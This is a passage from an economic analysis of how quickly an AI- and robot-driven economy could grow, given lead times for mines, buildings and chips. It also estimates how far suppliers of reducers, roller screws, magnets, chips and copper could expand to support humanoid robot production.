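The doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.69 / *g*. A long delay can make growth very slow, but it can't stop growth on its own. It also reduces the benefit of better technology. If *r* rises from 0.8 to 1.6, the doubling time halves when there is no delay, but with a 16-year delay it falls only from 5.8 years to 4.7.

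This model is too pessimistic about mines, because it makes every robot and machine tool wait as long as the slowest input. Suppose instead that only a share *w* of capital is slow and the rest enters service at once. To have enough slow capital in *L* years, the economy must start e^(*gL*) times as much of it now as it would without the delay:

*g* × (1 − *w* + *w* × e^(*gL*)) = *r*

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment. The table uses that share and an *r* of 0.8, close to Binder's estimate for an economy whose plants run day and night.

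| Delay | Doubling time if all capital waits | Doubling time if only the 4% in mining waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 years | 5.8 years | 2.8 years |

A three-year wait for mines lengthens the doubling time by only about ten weeks, which supports Davidson's reply. Even a 16-year wait leaves a doubling time of under three years. But the economy would then need about 55 mines in preparation for every one in operation, and to have started them 16 years earlier. The formula also leaves out how much ore there is.

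The full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which covers 398 industries, gives similar results. A two-year delay for buildings alone, which account for about half of the capital, cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. If the delay applies to all capital, the doubling time is 1.8 years.

Poorer ore matters even less in that calculation. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much equipment per tonne, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. Binder expects the equipment needed for these metals to actually increase two- to threefold over the first several doublings of the economy. Oil and gas matter more because they use far more capital than metal mining. If they took five times as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.58.

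### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates are for an economy that already makes the right mix of goods, which today's economy does not. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up about 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States now, and construction makes up about 20%, compared with 5%. The economy would have to build up those industries before it could grow at these rates.

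Binder modelled this change with a simpler, 71-sector version of the US data. In his model, a planner sets each sector's investment to reach the fastest-growing mix, while people keep consuming as much as they do today. Binder thought energy output was probably the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy. Energy output is also slow to grow, because new power plants require a lot of capital.

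If plants run day and night and new capital works immediately, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. If all new capital takes half a year to start working, the doubling takes about four years, and with a one-year delay it takes 5.6 years. The next doubling is faster, taking 1.4 years without a delay, about two years with a half-year delay and 2.2 years with a one-year delay.

A half-year delay postpones the first doubling by about 20 months, probably because delays add up along the supply chain. A new power plant needs turbines, the turbine factory needs machine tools, and the machine tool maker may need a new building first. Conventional suppliers face the same problem, for example when a screw plant has to wait for grinding machines.

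In most other ways the model is a poor guide to conventional suppliers. It assumes that AI and robots can already do all the work, and that the planner knows years in advance what each industry will need. Real suppliers have to guess what their customers will want and may wait for firm orders. The model also holds net exports fixed, so all the extra output comes from new American capacity, although most humanoids and many of their parts now come from China. A half-year delay is much shorter than the three to six years a new chip fab now takes to reach full output.

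The model is more useful for separating two effects of lead times. They can delay the first doubling by several years, because the industries the economy needs start out too small. Once those industries have grown, lead times slow growth less. A forecast that assumed a one-year doubling time from the start would therefore be several years too early.

### Can money make up for slow chip expansion?

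A commenter on the first part of Binder's series argued that chips could be the main obstacle. They thought it might be very hard to double leading-edge chip production every year with current technology, and doubted that huge spending could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry. They still expected fast growth overall, and thought chips might begin to limit it only after the economy had doubled about four times.

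Binder, who comments as djbinder, replied that chipmaking is only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that a larger industry can compensate for longer lead times. Davidson made the same argument about mines. Binder added that he hadn't studied chips in detail, and that the problem might not show up in his data because they group chipmaking into a larger sector.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated a similar question. Cotra said that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips she expects in a year or two. Lee thinks much of the difficulty is know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take decades to restart the fabs. Cotra expects AI to learn much of this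 know-how within ten years, because chipmakers would profit from training it to do so.

In a more formal forecast, *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt also point to a shortage of skilled people, which they conclude will probably keep the chips made by 2034 from providing more than 10³⁶ calculations in total. They still consider a large expansion plausible.

Binder is probably right about an economy that has had time to expand its chip industry, and the first reader is probably right about the years before that. If a fab takes five years to reach full output and demand doubles every year, chipmakers need 31 fabs' worth of capacity being built or ramped up for every fab at full output. They can't start that many when ASML already expects to fall short of demand for EUV machines. More money could lead ASML and its suppliers to expand further, but constructing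 buildings and training staff would also take years.

How much this matters for robots depends on where their AI runs. The main processors inside 100 million humanoids would take about 1.1 million wafers, or 11 months of leading-edge output at the rate VerWey estimated in 2021. Robot makers wouldn't need that many wafers until their production had doubled 11 times from the 2026 level.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes instead that the robots' AI runs in data centres, where one server with eight AI chips can handle the mental work of more than 100 workers. If each robot works around the clock and replaces about four workers, a million robots would need up to 320,000 chips. But that figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which plausible values span a factor of 10,000. If robots needed 100 times as much computing as assumed, a million of them would need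 about 30 million AI chips, and chips could become a serious obstacle much earlier.

### A demand shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière estimated what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. Unlike Binder, they assume that people run the factories and manage the expansion, so their scenario is much closer to the situation of conventional suppliers. They expect humanoid production to be about 200,000 a year at that point. The table gives their estimates for the end of 2030 and the doubling time each would require over the three years.

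| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | How likely Denain and Rivière consider it | Doubling time required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | clearly achievable | 9 to 12 months |
| 5 to 10 million | plausible | 6 to 8 months |
| above 15 million | only if things go unusually well | under 6 months |

If growth in humanoid production sped up as much as growth did in past demand shocks, output would reach 10 to 30 million a year. Denain and Rivière's final estimates are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, and makers of scarce parts would need about a year to start catching up. That leaves only about two years of production at full speed. Their central estimate for four-legged robots is somewhat higher, at 8 to 15 million a year, because these robots are simpler and start from a larger base.

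The "clearly achievable" range looks slightly too confident. Reducer makers are on course to quadruple their output by 2030. If existing customers keep buying as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as they do now, that would leave enough for 1.5 million humanoids. Strain wave reducers could be scarcer. If the world makes only about 3.5 million a year, quadrupling that would supply fewer than 1.2 million humanoids with 12 each, even with no other buyers. Robot makers would then need simpler designs, different reducers or a faster expansion.

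Making ten million humanoids would be much harder. It would take 60 million planetary reducers, about 20 times present output, and about 33,000 grinding machines to make the roller screws. Machine makers would have to start expanding almost as soon as demand surged.

Other inputs would need to grow much less. Ten million humanoids would use about 10% of current world output of rare-earth magnets and 0.4% of its copper, and their onboard processors would take about a month of leading-edge chip output at the 2021 rate. If companies decided to build new fabs or mines after the shock, these would contribute little by the end of 2030. Robot makers could still get most of what they needed by outbidding other buyers, although makers outside China might struggle to get magnets.

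The disagreement about speed narrows over a longer period. In the debate with Cotra, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with full human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. If production starts at 50,000 a year, manufacturers will have built 100 million robots after about ten years if output doubles annually, or about 18 if it doubles every two years. Cotra and Lee differ more about when such a robot will exist and whether its hands and joints will last. Lee points out that a robot that needs factory repairs every week would be uneconomic, no matter how many could be made.

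### What suppliers could add within 15 years

The table below gives estimates of how far conventional suppliers could raise world output if buyers placed large, lasting orders today. A figure of 2 means twice the present yearly output. The second column shows what share of present output building a million humanoids would use.

| Input | Share for a million humanoids | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
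|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 200% | 1.3–1.5 | 2–10 | 4–30 | 16 or more | 60 or more |
| Planetary roller screws | 67% | about 1 | 2–5 | 3–15 | 12 or more | 50 or more |
| Rare-earth magnets | 1% | 1.1–1.3 | 1.3–2 | 1.5–3.5 | 2 or more | 3 or more |
| Leading-edge chips | 1% | 1.1–1.2 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 | 4 or more | 7 or more |
| Mature chips | under 1% | 1.1 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.4–2.5 | 2 or more | 3 or more |
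| Specialty chemicals and materials | 2% or less | 1–1.1 | 1.2–2 | 1.4–4 | 2 or more | 2.5 or more |
| Copper | 0.04% | 1.02–1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.1–1.25 | 1.3–1.7 | 1.5–2.5 |

These are rough estimates, built as follows:

- For reducers, the lower figures continue makers' current expansion plans, and the higher ones use the 10- to 30-fold rise that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a demand shock. Roller screws follow the same path a year later, because their makers have to wait for grinding machines.
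- For magnets, the lower figures continue the growth in demand since 2015, and the higher ones assume that the whole industry expands as fast as the Chinese company JL Mag did between 2022 and 2024.
- For chips, the lower figures assume growth of 14% a year for leading-edge capacity and 7% for mature capacity. The higher ones allow for expansions at existing sites within about three years and new fabs at full output within five.
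- For specialty materials, the slow case is Fuso's polishing silica, with 20% more capacity in three years, and the fast case is Nittobo's glass cloth, which is due to more than triple in four.
- For copper, the lower figures continue growth of about 2.5% a year, and the higher ones add metal from mine expansions, scrap and known deposits as prices rise.

The 10- and 15-year figures are the least certain. Except for copper, they only continue the slower rate, so a lasting boom could take output well above them. By then suppliers would have had time to build several plants one after another, and output would depend more on their willingness to keep investing than on the lead time of any single plant. The table leaves out motors and standard bearings because their makers could probably expand at least as fast as reducer makers, and robots would use a smaller share of the motors and bearings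 they produce.

If robot makers could buy all the extra output, reducers would run short first. Within a year, reducer makers could add enough for 150,000 to 250,000 more humanoids. The extra magnets and leading-edge chips would each be enough for about 10 million, and 2% more copper would be enough for 46 million. After three years, the extra reducers would be enough for between 500,000 and 4.5 million humanoids. Other buyers may want more as well, though, and AI data centres could easily take all the extra leading-edge chips.
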